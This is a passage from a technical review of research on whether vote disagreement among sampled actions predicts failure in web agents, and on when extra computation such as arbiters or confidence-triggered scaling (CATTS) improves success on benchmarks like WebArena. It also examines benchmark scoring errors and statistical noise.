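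The audit by Gan and colleagues suggests that much of what happens late in a run is a consequence of what happened earlier. According to the GPT 5.5 agent's own running estimates, its first two actions advanced the task by an average of 24 and 19 percentage points, and its sixth by only 4. Later actions were disproportionately devoted to checking, recovering from errors and repeating earlier exploration. Gan and colleagues did not measure agreement, but they marked the first error in each failed run that seriously reduced its chance of success. If someone sampled several actions per step and marked runs in this way, they could compare agreement before and after the error. A simpler test is whether disagreement in the first two or three steps predicts the outcome.

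A run can still succeed after late disagreement. In one example from *NorthCUA Technical Report*, the agent had to find a store's best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. It tried to group the sales report by quarter, but the site had no such option and the action timed out. The agent then opened the menu, saw that it offered only day, month and year, chose month, and entered the first and last dates of the quarter. It gave the right answer at its thirteenth decision. There are no vote counts for this run, but samples might well disagree at a step like the one after the timeout.

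Samples from a failing agent do not always disagree, either. Gan and colleagues classified 102 failures, and in 32 of them the main problem was scrolling up and down without learning anything new. In another 12, the agent repeated an action or a search, or moved back and forth between the same pages. Samples can agree during loops like these, and they can also agree when the agent answers too early, which caused 13 of the failures.

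Lee and colleagues' agent may show less of this agreement than others would, because their software detects and blocks repeated ineffective actions. It then sends the model an error message and lets it try again up to five times. This could move the agent from a loop in which its samples agreed to a search for alternatives on which they disagree. If so, some of the late disagreement in failed runs comes from the software around the model, and without this check an agent's samples might agree more in failed runs. This is speculation, but removing the check and plotting the votes again would test it.

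### When several actions are good

Disagreement can also be harmless. Lee and colleagues' agent can search for a product by calling the search tool, which types the query and submits it, or by typing the query and then clicking a button. Because the software groups only actions of the same type, it counts these as different votes even though they lead to the same page of results. Such disagreement probably occurs in successful runs too, so it is more likely to weaken the observed link between disagreement and failure than to create one.

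A vote count can't distinguish harmless disagreement from confusion. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WebUncertainty*, try to separate the two cases. Their agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions, scores the pages they lead to, and backs away from the ones that look poor. It measures uncertainty from confidence scores that the model states, without counting votes. The model proposes *K* candidate actions and gives each one a score *cᵢ*. The software then computes the average score *E*, and the entropy *H* of the scores after rescaling them to sum to 1. It divides *H* by ln *K* so that it runs from 0 to 1. From these it derives two quantities:

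epistemic uncertainty = 1 − *E*

aleatoric uncertainty = *H* × *E*

Epistemic uncertainty is meant to measure a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty is meant to measure how many options seem good. If three candidates each score 0.9, epistemic uncertainty is 0.1 and aleatoric uncertainty is 0.9. If each scores 0.1, epistemic uncertainty is 0.9 and aleatoric uncertainty is 0.1. In both cases, votes that followed the scores would split evenly.

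When a page scores poorly, the search uses epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide what to do next. If both are high, it penalizes the path heavily. If only epistemic uncertainty is high, it applies a milder penalty and goes back to try other branches. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, it tries the other candidates. If both are low, it generates new ones.

The formulas can indicate a substantial lack of knowledge even when the model has a very clear preference. If the model gives one candidate a score of 0.95 and two others 0.05 each, *E* is 0.35 and epistemic uncertainty is 0.65, although a vote among samples from the same model would probably be close to unanimous.

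With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent completed 46.9% of WebArena tasks, while the best other agent that Zhang and colleagues ran on the same model completed 43.1%. To see what the action uncertainty contributed, they removed it and used ordinary tree search, with Qwen-Max as the model. The success rate on WebArena fell from 40.1% to 36.7%, a difference of about 28 tasks. On 129 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, it fell by 9.3 percentage points, or 12 tasks.

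This ablation removes both the confidence scores and the rules for responding to poor pages, so the gain could come from the rules. A better control would keep the rules but shuffle the confidence scores among the steps. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether tasks with higher uncertainty failed more often. Their result is modest evidence that a search built around stated confidence works better than one without it, but it provides little evidence about whether disagreement among samples predicts failure.

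### Errors in the success checks

Any such prediction also depends on the record of which runs succeeded, and WebArena's record contains many errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 WebArena runs that the benchmark had scored as failures and judged that five had done the task. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. The sample is small, so the true share of scored failures that were successes could be from about 10% to 42%. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs from five benchmarks and also found that rule-based checks tend to miss successes. *WebChoreArena* (2025) reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three different agents had all failed, and found faults in about 134 of them, with 75 errors in the task or its reference answer and 59 problems with the check.

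If the checks missed successes at random, they would lower the AUROC only slightly. An AUROC of 0.75 would fall to 0.72 at the worst error rate in Gan and colleagues' audit, and to 0.70 at the rate Dong and colleagues found.

But the errors may not be random. The faults counted in *WebChoreArena* include ambiguous task descriptions. When an instruction can be read in two ways, the samples may split between the readings, while the check accepts only one. Disagreement would then correlate with recorded failure because the task is badly written, and would look like a better predictor than it is. Formatting errors have the opposite effect, because they cause correct, unanimous answers to be recorded as failures. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Dong and colleagues, like Gan and colleagues, audited only failures, so neither counted runs that the checks wrongly accepted.

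For *WebArena Verified*, the most thorough repair, researchers audited all 812 tasks. They clarified ambiguous instructions, replaced text-fragment matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, and made the checks inspect a site's stored data when a task is supposed to change something. Repeating Lee and colleagues' analysis on this version would remove much of the doubt about the labels.

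### How the agents studied compare with current ones

Lee and colleagues' agent succeeded on 38.8% of WebArena-Lite tasks with one sample per step and 43.2% with ten. The best current agents do far better on WebArena.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | Lee and colleagues, ten samples per step | 43.2% |
| WebArena | WebUncertainty with GPT-4 Turbo | 46.9% |
| WebArena | WebTactix | 74.3% |
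| WebArena Verified | NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% |
| WebArena Verified | GPT-6 Astra | 71.6% |

The WebTactix score comes from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. The score leaves out 13 tasks that the project listed as not applicable, and counting those as failures would lower it to 73.2%. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a newer and harder benchmark, the best agents reach 62.3%.

These scores aren't strictly comparable. WebArena-Lite leaves out the much harder tasks that span several websites. NorthCUA-Pro completed 76.3% of the single-site tasks in WebArena Verified but only 35.4% of the multi-site ones, so 76.3% is the fairer comparison with 43.2%. Some teams have also changed how they check success. *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced text matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

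The software around the model also makes a large difference to scores. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists WebArena scores for GPT-4o ranging from 13.1% for the model alone to 54.6% in the best agent system. This may be why Gan and colleagues' agents, which used the newer GPT 5.5 and were limited to 15 or 25 steps, passed the automatic check on only 26% to 31% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, fewer than Lee and colleagues' agent.

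Still, the entropy and margin profiles come from an agent that fails more than half of its tasks. The strongest agents fail about a quarter, and those failures may look different. If better agents mostly avoid getting lost on a website, a larger share of their failures could come from misreading the task the same way every time, and disagreement would then identify fewer of them. Or better agents may get lost less often but show just as much disagreement when they do. Testing this would require vote counts from the strongest agents, split by outcome as Lee and colleagues did for their agent.

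## Does spending more computation on disputed steps raise success?

If disagreement marks the steps where an agent is likely to go wrong, extra computation should help more at those steps than at others. Lee and colleagues tested this by adding a second model call at disputed steps and deciding the other steps by vote. On WebArena-Lite, their best success rate was 47.9%, compared with 42.4% for voting alone. The improvement is probably real, but roughly half of it seems to come from picking the best of several noisy runs.

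### More votes at every step

The simplest way to use more computation is to sample more actions at every step and execute the most common one. On WebArena-Lite, success rose from 38.8% with one sample to 43.2% with ten, but twenty gave no clear further improvement (the paper reports both 43.0% and 43.8%). On GoBrowse, success rose from 86.9% to 88.0% with ten samples and was 87.8% with twenty. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty.

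Gains from voting should level off once the model's most likely action is almost certain to win. On WebArena-Lite, the top action's average share is 0.76. If a model chooses between two actions and picks one with probability 0.76, that action wins the vote 91% of the time with five samples, 96% with ten and 99% with twenty, so there is little to gain from taking more than ten.

That doesn't explain why voting made the agent worse on Online-Mind2Web. Voting may suppress random choices that sometimes help a stuck agent escape. Suppose an agent is stuck on a page where each sample has a 0.7 probability of choosing a useless action and otherwise chooses the one that would free it. The agent has an 83% chance of getting out within five steps if it takes one sample per step, but only about a 15% chance if it takes a vote among twenty. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Lee and colleagues'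 software blocks some repeated actions, which should reduce the effect.

More elaborate uses of computation also had limited benefits. Lee and colleagues had the model combine and rewrite its candidate actions over several rounds, and with 80 model calls per step it completed 43.6% of WebArena-Lite tasks. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) studied small models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In one design, a planner proposed several plans at each step and a judge picked one. More plans raised success, but not enough to justify the added computation, and a single model that acted directly did better with far fewer tokens. Allowing more steps also helped little. Agents ran out of steps less often, but more of them wrongly treated the task as done and stopped early.

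### Letting a model choose the action

Voting uses only the number of samples that proposed each candidate action. Lee and colleagues therefore tried an *arbiter*, an extra model call that takes the task, the previous actions, the current page and the distinct candidates, then picks one. It is instructed to prefer actions that make concrete progress, target visible and relevant elements, avoid repetition, fit the history and can be carried out on the page.

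Having the arbiter choose at every step made little difference on WebArena-Lite. Lee and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of 3 to 20 candidates and 1 to 20 arbiter calls. Success ranged from 41.2% to 45.7%, with no clear trend, and averaged 43.4%. The arbiter helped more on Online-Mind2Web, where the agent, with five candidates, completed 27.4% of tasks using the arbiter and 20.2% using voting.

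Lee and colleagues suspected that the arbiter helped at some steps and did harm at others. At the grocery-store step, one of their examples, nine of ten samples proposed scrolling down, which was right because the "Meat Substitutes" category was further down the page. The arbiter instead chose the remaining candidate, a click on "Pantry Staples", which led to the wrong category, and the run failed. In their logs, executing the majority action led to success. The arbiter's instructions may have contributed to the error, since clicking a visible category looks more like concrete progress than scrolling does.

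The researchers counted how often the arbiter overrode a strong consensus, defined as a vote margin above 0.7, in 495 runs (three for each of the 165 tasks).

| Overrides of a strong consensus | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| One | 36.6% |
| Two or more | 29.6% |

Runs with at least one override succeeded 35.0% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives *p* = 0.026 for the difference in success rate between these runs and runs with no overrides.

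Run length could produce this pattern even if overrides don't cause failure, because failed runs tend to be longer and longer runs give the arbiter more opportunities to override. Suppose 44% of Lee and colleagues' runs succeeded, successful runs took ten decisions and failed runs took 15.5 (the medians for the best NorthCUA agent), and each decision had a 2.1% chance of an override that didn't affect the outcome. The success rates would then be 46.9% with no override, 36% with one and 25% with two or more, which are close to the rates in the table.

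The test also treats the 495 runs as independent. Three runs of the same task often share an outcome, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value suggests. A much better test would be to return to each override, execute the majority action instead, and compare how the two runs end.

A second comparison is less affected by run length. Lee and colleagues grouped tasks by average entropy and compared the arbiter with voting in each group. The arbiter did 4.4 percentage points worse than voting when entropy was below 0.3, and 4 to 6 points better when it was higher. Task difficulty alone can't explain these differences, because the two methods were compared on similar tasks. However, each action affects which pages the agent visits next, and therefore the average entropy used to group the tasks.

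Even if overrides are as harmful as they look, preventing them would raise success only modestly. Working back from the published percentages suggests that about 375 runs had no override, 93 had one and 27 had two or more. Those counts imply an overall success rate of 44.0%, which matches the reported score for the arbiter with ten candidates. If overrides caused the entire difference in success between runs with and without them, preventing them would raise the overall rate from 44.0% to 46.9%, or by about five tasks out of 165.

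### Calling the arbiter only when the vote is split

Lee and colleagues' method, Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling (CATTS), uses the vote to decide whether to call the arbiter. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It samples *N* actions from the model.
2. It groups equivalent actions and counts the votes for each group.
3. It computes an uncertainty score *U*, either the vote entropy *H* or one minus the vote margin, 1 − Δ.
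4. If *U* is at or below a threshold τ, it executes the most popular action.
5. If *U* is above τ, it calls the arbiter and executes the action that the arbiter picks.

With the margin score and a threshold of 0.5, the nine-to-one vote in the grocery store has *U* = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the agent scrolls down without calling the arbiter. The hypothetical 5/3/2 vote has *U* = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the arbiter chooses the action. With five samples, a four-to-one vote has *U* = 0.4 and a three-to-two vote has *U* = 0.8, so the software calls the arbiter whenever fewer than four samples agree.

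The table gives the success rates that Lee and colleagues report. The first three rows are for gpt-oss-120b, and the last two are for other models, which they tested to check that the result carries over.

| Benchmark | Samples | One sample | Voting | Arbiter at every step | CATTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite | 5 | 38.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% | 47.9% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 5 | 22.6% | 20.2% | 27.4% | 32.0% |
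| GoBrowse | 10 | 86.9% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 90.4% |
| WebArena-Lite, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 5 | not given | 42.2% | 43.2% | 44.0% |
| WebArena-Lite, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 5 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 35.8% | 40.6% |

CATTS has the highest score in every row. It sometimes makes an extra call, but on WebArena-Lite it used fewer tokens than voting (405,000 per task compared with 460,000), probably because its runs were shorter. It still used about four times as many tokens as an agent that samples once per step.

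On Online-Mind2Web, using the arbiter at every step accounts for 7.2 points of CATTS's 11.8-point gain over voting, and restricting it to disputed steps adds the other 4.6. Voting is a weak baseline there because it did worse than a single sample, which CATTS beats by 9.4 points. WebArena-Lite is the clearer test of whether disputed steps are the right ones for extra computation, because using the arbiter at every step scores about the same as plain voting. Calling the arbiter at a random half of the steps would probably also score about 43%, though Lee and colleagues don't report such a control.

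They also compared CATTS with DeepConf, a method that judges each sample by the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. With ten samples on WebArena-Lite, the three versions of DeepConf completed between 40.6% and 43.8% of tasks, about the same as voting. On Online-Mind2Web, the best version completed 24.7% with three samples and 20.0% with ten. DeepConf did much better on the short tasks in GoBrowse, completing 90.3% with twenty samples. That was almost the same as CATTS, but DeepConf used more than twice as many tokens.

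*Beyond Confidence* (2026) used DeepConf to choose among the answers from complete runs of agents that search for information. DeepConf beat a majority vote in 12 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in six and did worse in two, both with gpt-oss-120b, the model in Lee and colleagues' main experiments. With that model on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, DeepConf scored 29.3% and voting 30.0%. With MiniMax-M2.7, DeepConf scored 46.0% and voting 40.7%. DeepConf's weak results on web tasks may therefore partly reflect the choice of model.

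### How much of the gain is luck?

At 47.9%, the method completed nine more of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks than voting did. Lee and colleagues tried seven thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and chose the best one using the same tasks they report results on, so some of this advantage is likely luck.

The threshold success rates also appear to come from single runs. The paper doesn't state the number of runs, so this is an inference from the rates themselves. Lee and colleagues tested every threshold with two uncertainty scores and four sample sizes, for a total of 56 settings. All 56 success rates correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 165, as single runs would give. An average over three runs would usually include a fraction of a task, as several of the voting and arbiter scores do, so 56 such averages would be very unlikely to all come out whole.

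The score from a single run of 165 tasks has a standard error of about 3.9 percentage points if the tasks are treated as a random sample of all similar tasks. Comparing two methods on the same tasks is less noisy than this suggests, because task difficulty affects both scores. The relevant noise is then the change in score when the same method is run again.

The threshold results include such repeats. With three samples, a vote can only split 3–0, 2–1 or 1–1–1, so 1 − Δ can only be 0, 0.67 or 1. Every margin threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore gives the same rule, which is to call the arbiter unless all three samples agree. The five scores for this rule were 44.8%, 43.6%, 46.1%, 43.0% and 43.6%. Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 are also equivalent to each other, but they scored 44.2% and 47.3%.

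Pooling these repeats with the matching ones for entropy gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 points between runs of the same rule. The standard deviation across all 56 settings is about the same, so there is no sign that the choice of threshold matters. If all seven thresholds were equally good, the best of seven runs would still score about 2.1 points above their average by chance. Lee and colleagues report an average of 45.6% across thresholds, and adding 2.1 points gives 47.7%, almost exactly the best result.

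Noise of this size is normal for agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. They conclude that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

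The average over many settings is more trustworthy than the result from the best one. CATTS completed an average of 44.9% of tasks across all 56 settings, while voting averaged 42.5% over the same four sample sizes and an arbiter at every step averaged 43.3%. With this many runs, the 2.4-point gain over voting is unlikely to be due to random variation between runs. But it amounts to about four of the 165 tasks, and a different set of tasks might produce a different result.

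To defend their choice of threshold, Lee and colleagues ran a calibration study in which they repeatedly drew a small share of the tasks, picked the threshold that did best on those, and measured its success rate on the full benchmark. With 10% of the tasks, the chosen threshold averaged about one point below the best threshold on WebArena-Lite. On Online-Mind2Web, the gap was 1.1 points for entropy and 1.8 for the margin. They conclude that a user can find a good threshold with little data.

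The losses would also be small if the threshold hardly mattered. With ten samples and the margin score on WebArena-Lite, a threshold picked at random would lose 1.3 points on average, and the calibrated one lost 1.0. The study also selects and evaluates thresholds on the same recorded runs, so a run that was lucky on many tasks looks good in both steps. Selecting the threshold on one set of runs and testing it on new ones would avoid this.

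The same problem affects their finding that separate thresholds for each website beat the best single threshold. When they used half the tasks for calibration, separate thresholds with entropy scored 2.1 points higher on WebArena-Lite. But because the scores are noisy, picking the best of seven thresholds separately for each of five websites will usually beat the best single threshold, even if all seven are equally good.

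Results with a fixed threshold are less vulnerable to selection. Lee and colleagues recommend 0.5 as a default, and the last three rows of the results table use it with the margin score. The gains over voting are 2.4 points on GoBrowse, 1.8 with Gemini and 6.1 with Qwen3.5. The first two are averages of three runs, while the Qwen3.5 scores again all correspond to whole numbers of tasks. The GoBrowse gain also calls for some caution, because one sample per step scored 86.9% in this experiment but 83.3% in the earlier test of grouping. That 3.6-point difference, which Lee and colleagues do not explain, is larger than the gain from CATTS.

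### A test with other models

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, built their own version of CATTS and chose its threshold on a separate development set, which avoids tuning on the test tasks. They tested it on recorded steps from phone, web and desktop tasks. The model saw one screenshot and proposed an action, which counted as correct if it matched the recorded one closely enough. The nine candidates at each step were the model's greedy choice and eight samples.

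They also tested Bel, their own method for choosing among the same candidates without using the vote. For each candidate, Bel marks the proposed click on a copy of the screenshot and uses a separate model to estimate the probability that the action is correct. It replaces the greedy action only if that action scores poorly and another scores better.

| Model | Test sets | Voting | CATTS | Bel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
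| GUI-R1-3B | Average of six | 61.5% | 61.7% | 65.4% |
| GUI-R1-7B | Average of six | 65.5% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Average of six | 48.3% | 51.8% | 58.8% |
| GUI-R1-3B | Multimodal-Mind2Web | 42.5% | 42.3% | 50.8% |
| GUI-R1-7B | Multimodal-Mind2Web | 49.8% | 48.4% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Multimodal-Mind2Web | 20.4% | 21.1% | 32.5% |

CATTS made almost no difference for the two GUI-R1 models and did worse than voting on Multimodal-Mind2Web. It raised the weakest model's score by 3.5 points on the six main test sets. It did worse than voting in every test where the model only had to click on a described element.

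These results don't directly contradict Lee and colleagues. The models have only three to seven billion parameters, and each served as its own arbiter, so the arbiter may have been too weak to improve on the vote. Recorded steps also can't show whether a better choice would have changed the outcome of a whole task. But the results show that a split vote is useful only if something better than the vote can settle it. Bel's larger gains came from a better way of judging the actions.

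A better judge can also make the threshold unnecessary. Fan and colleagues tried a version with a separate eight-billion-parameter model as the judge. For both GUI-R1 models, the setting that worked best on the development set let the judge choose at every step, however strong the consensus was. Protecting a strong consensus helps when the judge is worse than the majority at those steps, so as judges improve, the reason to skip them becomes mainly that it saves computation.

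### Predicting failure and predicting benefit

Disagreement can be a good guide to where extra computation helps even if it can't predict which tasks will fail. Suppose every run has ten steps, one of them disputed, and any wrong action ruins the run. At the disputed step, the vote is right 45% of the time and the arbiter 50%. At each of the nine routine steps, the vote is right 99.5% of the time and the arbiter 99%. Then the chances of success are:

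- voting: 0.45 × 0.995⁹ = 43.0%
- arbiter at every step: 0.50 × 0.99⁹ = 45.7%
- arbiter only at the disputed step: 0.50 × 0.995⁹ = 47.8%

Every run here has the same amount of disagreement, so disagreement predicts the outcome no better than guessing. Using disagreement to decide when to call the arbiter still raises success by almost five points.

Disagreement can also be an excellent warning of failure but a poor reason to use more computation. If a lost agent's samples are spread over actions that don't advance the task, the arbiter has nothing useful to choose. The success of CATTS is therefore evidence about which steps benefit from an arbiter, but it gives little evidence of how well disagreement predicts failure.

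Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, define the benefit of extra computation at a state *s* as

*U*(*T*, *s*) = E[*R* | action chosen by *T*] − E[*R* | the agent's usual action],

where *T* is the extra procedure and *R* is the final reward. This *U* is a benefit, unlike the uncertainty score in CATTS, and it can be negative. To estimate it, they copied the environment at a given step, tried both actions from there, and compared the rewards.

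They then measured how this benefit correlated with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, another measure of uncertainty. On WebShop, the correlation was positive for all three small models they tested, so extra computation helped more when the model was less certain. On FEVER, where an agent searches Wikipedia to check a claim, the correlation was −0.12 for Qwen3-4B, −0.16 for Phi-3.5 and +0.43 for Llama-3.1. The same level of uncertainty could therefore justify extra computation with one model but count against it with another.

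They also tested CATTS with five samples per step. When the vote split, the agent tried several continuations in a copy of the environment and kept the one with the highest reward. This is a more powerful aid than Lee and colleagues' arbiter because it uses the benchmark's own scoring. With Qwen3-4B on FEVER, the agent completed 32.2% of tasks with CATTS and 37.0% with no extra computation. On WebShop, it completed 16.0% with CATTS, 7.2% with no extra computation, and 43.0% with extra computation at every step. Uncertainty was associated with greater benefit on WebShop, so the more likely problem there is that the votes split too rarely to trigger the extra search when it was needed.

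Li and colleagues suggest that uncertain states come in two kinds. In some, the agent has several workable options, and comparing them helps. In others, it lacks information, so trying out continuations only builds on a bad starting point. They tested this on questions that require searching Wikipedia. Giving the agent the relevant evidence in advance raised the correlation between entropy and benefit from −0.04 to +0.31, as they predicted. But restricting the evidence it could find also raised the correlation, to +0.12, although their explanation implies that it should have fallen.

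The DIAL method learns from experience when extra computation helps. It first uses extra computation at random steps over 50 attempts and records whether this improved the reward. It then fits a simple model that predicts the benefit from several features, including the step number, the number of available actions and the entropy. With Qwen3-4B on WebShop, DIAL completed 43.8% of tasks, about as many as using extra computation at every step, but it used less than half the tokens.

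## Are tasks on which whole runs agree more likely to succeed?

An agent run several times on each task tends to complete the tasks on which its runs agree. But much of this link reflects how hard the tasks are, and in some environments the length of a single run predicts success about as well as agreement among several. The best measure of agreement also varies, because a measure that gives nearly every task the same score can't rank them.

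Lee and colleagues' votes concern only the next action, but the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues for judging an agent's uncertainty over the whole run, partly because errors accumulate across steps.

### Ten runs of each question

Mehta tested whole-run agreement on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained those facts. The agent could search for titles, retrieve a text, or finish with an answer. Four models, all since superseded, attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, making 8,000 runs.

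Mehta counted how many distinct sequences of actions the ten runs contained. Accuracy was much higher on questions with few sequences.

| Model | Average number of sequences | Accuracy, at most two sequences | Accuracy, four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 82.3% | 64.7% |

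The count is more useful for comparing questions than for comparing models. Gemini's runs agreed more than Llama's, but Gemini was slightly less accurate overall (72.2% against 73.7%).

Agreement detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC of 0.62 for Claude, 0.69 for GPT-5, 0.71 for Llama and 0.78 for Gemini. These figures use the best measure for each model, which was the number of sequences for Gemini and the entropy of the answers for the others. Mehta chose the measures after seeing the results, so the values would probably be slightly lower on new questions.

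### What is left after controlling for difficulty

To check how much of the link comes from difficulty, Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the average accuracy of all four models and sorted the questions into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard ones. The table shows how much more accurate each model was on questions with at most two sequences than on those with four or more, in percentage points. The last column gives the average across the three groups, weighted by their number of questions.

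| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 | 7.5 |

Between a quarter and two fifths of the gap remains for three models, and none remains for Claude. Mehta's partial correlations, which treat difficulty as a continuous quantity, show a similar pattern. The partial correlation between accuracy and the number of sequences was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta attributes Claude's result to a ceiling effect, because Claude answered most questions consistently and correctly.

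Two features of the analysis make the remaining effect look smaller than it is. The difficulty estimate includes the accuracy of the model under study, so controlling for it removes part of the effect being measured. Averaging the accuracy of only the other three models would avoid this. The scoring also rejected some correct answers to hard questions, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had "Pasek & Paul". With a more lenient score based on shared words, the gap on hard questions was positive for all four models, at 9 to 16 points.

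### Voting and filtering

An agent can use several runs to vote on its answer or to *filter* questions, answering only those on which the runs agree. Mehta simulated both by drawing three of the ten recorded runs for each question.

| Model | One run | Vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
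| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two points. Mehta contrasts this with the gains of 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues found on reasoning problems, and suggests that an early wrong action puts an agent on a bad path that voting can't correct. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Wang and colleagues used up to 40 samples. With ten runs, voting added 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, and lowered Gemini's score by 0.4.

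Filtering raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models, but that accuracy counts only the questions the filter kept. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 with the filter would answer about 55 and get 49 right. Voting on all 100 would get 80 right, including about 31 of the 45 that the filter leaves unanswered. Filtering therefore loses 31 or 32 right answers to avoid 13 wrong ones. If leaving a question unanswered does no harm, this is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

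Many of the declined questions had answers that differed only in wording. Mehta's results for questions on which at least two of the three runs agreed imply that accuracy on the rest, where all three answers counted as different, was about 69% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude and 76% for Gemini. If three answers really differ, at most one can be right, so picking one without further information would succeed no more than a third of the time. A filter that grouped equivalent answers should be able to answer more questions.

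Gemini gained only 1.2 points from filtering. Mehta attributes this to a high rate of consistent errors, but Gemini's rate was 9%, the same as GPT-5's and lower than Claude's 10%. Mehta calculated that rate from action sequences, whereas the filter compares answers. Gemini gave the same wrong answer in all three runs on about 17% of questions, so it probably often reached the same wrong answer through different actions. Filtering Gemini by its actions would have worked much better. It was right 86.5% of the time on the 61% of questions where its runs followed at most two different action sequences, though finding those questions took ten runs instead of three.

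A single threshold can also decline more questions of a kind that the model answers more accurately. On the first 100 questions, Llama was right more often on yes-or-no comparisons (80.0%) than on questions that required linking several facts (75.7%). But the most common answer made up a smaller share of the sampled answers on the comparisons (62.4% against 76.6%), so a filter would have declined more of them.

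### Sampling settings can hide disagreement

At temperature 0.7, more than 99% of Gemini's runs at first repeated the same actions. Mehta traced this to the service that provided the model, which did not fully apply the temperature unless *top-p* was below 1. Top-p restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together reach a given probability. Lowering it normally makes outputs less varied, but here a value of 0.95 switched random sampling on, and Gemini then averaged 3.2 different action sequences per question. Without that correction, Gemini's runs would have agreed on nearly every question, so their agreement would have been almost no help in predicting success.

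Mehta also varied the temperature on 20 questions, with five runs of each. Llama produced 2.3 distinct sequences per question at temperature zero and 3.3 at 0.7, with 82% accuracy at both. Claude produced 1.0 and 1.7, with 85% accuracy at both. Llama's variation at temperature zero shows that this setting doesn't guarantee identical runs.

Even when sampling works as intended, the samples may hardly vary. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, studied single function calls, in which a model picks a function and fills in its arguments. Eight small and medium-sized models gave tokens an average probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 on trivia questions. Ten samples fell into 3.4 distinct groups on average, compared with 6.4 for trivia. In one example, a model added an argument, *year=1882*, that the correct call did not contain. The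 model was slightly uncertain about the word "year", but every sample included it.

The entropy of ten samples predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the probability that the model assigned to a single output. Ignoring the order of arguments when grouping the samples raised entropy's AUROC to 0.74. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5, or drawing 30 samples, closed the gap between the two measures on requests that the available functions could satisfy. So agreement can predict errors poorly because the samples are too few or too similar to reveal the model's uncertainty.

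### Comparing actions only at the same state

Counting distinct sequences treats two runs as different even if one merely takes an extra look around, and comparing runs position by position can pair actions from different situations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, avoid both problems by comparing actions only where runs reached the same situation. Their method takes ten runs of a task and does the following:

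1. It describes each situation as a *state*, which combines the current surroundings with relevant history. In WebShop, the simulated online shop, a state includes the current page, the product, the selected options and the product pages already opened.
2. It merges identical states from different runs, even if the runs reached them at different steps.
3. At each state *v*, it takes one action from each run that passed through and computes *S*(*v*), their pairwise agreement. Both the name and the arguments must match. If a run returned to a state, only its last action there counts. A state that only one run visited scores zero.
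4. It multiplies each *S*(*v*) by *n*(*v*), the number of runs that visited the state, and adds up the results.
5. It divides the sum by the total number of actions in all the runs:

*S* = Σ *n*(*v*) *S*(*v*) / Σ *Tᵢ*,

where *Tᵢ* is the number of actions in run *i*.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. At the initial state, five runs looked around and five went straight to the first countertop, so 20 of the 45 pairs of runs chose the same action and *S*(*v*) is 0.44. Among the five runs that had looked around, the next actions scored 0.60, the value for a four-to-one split. All ten runs later converged at the second countertop and took the same actions from there on, so every remaining shared state scored 1.

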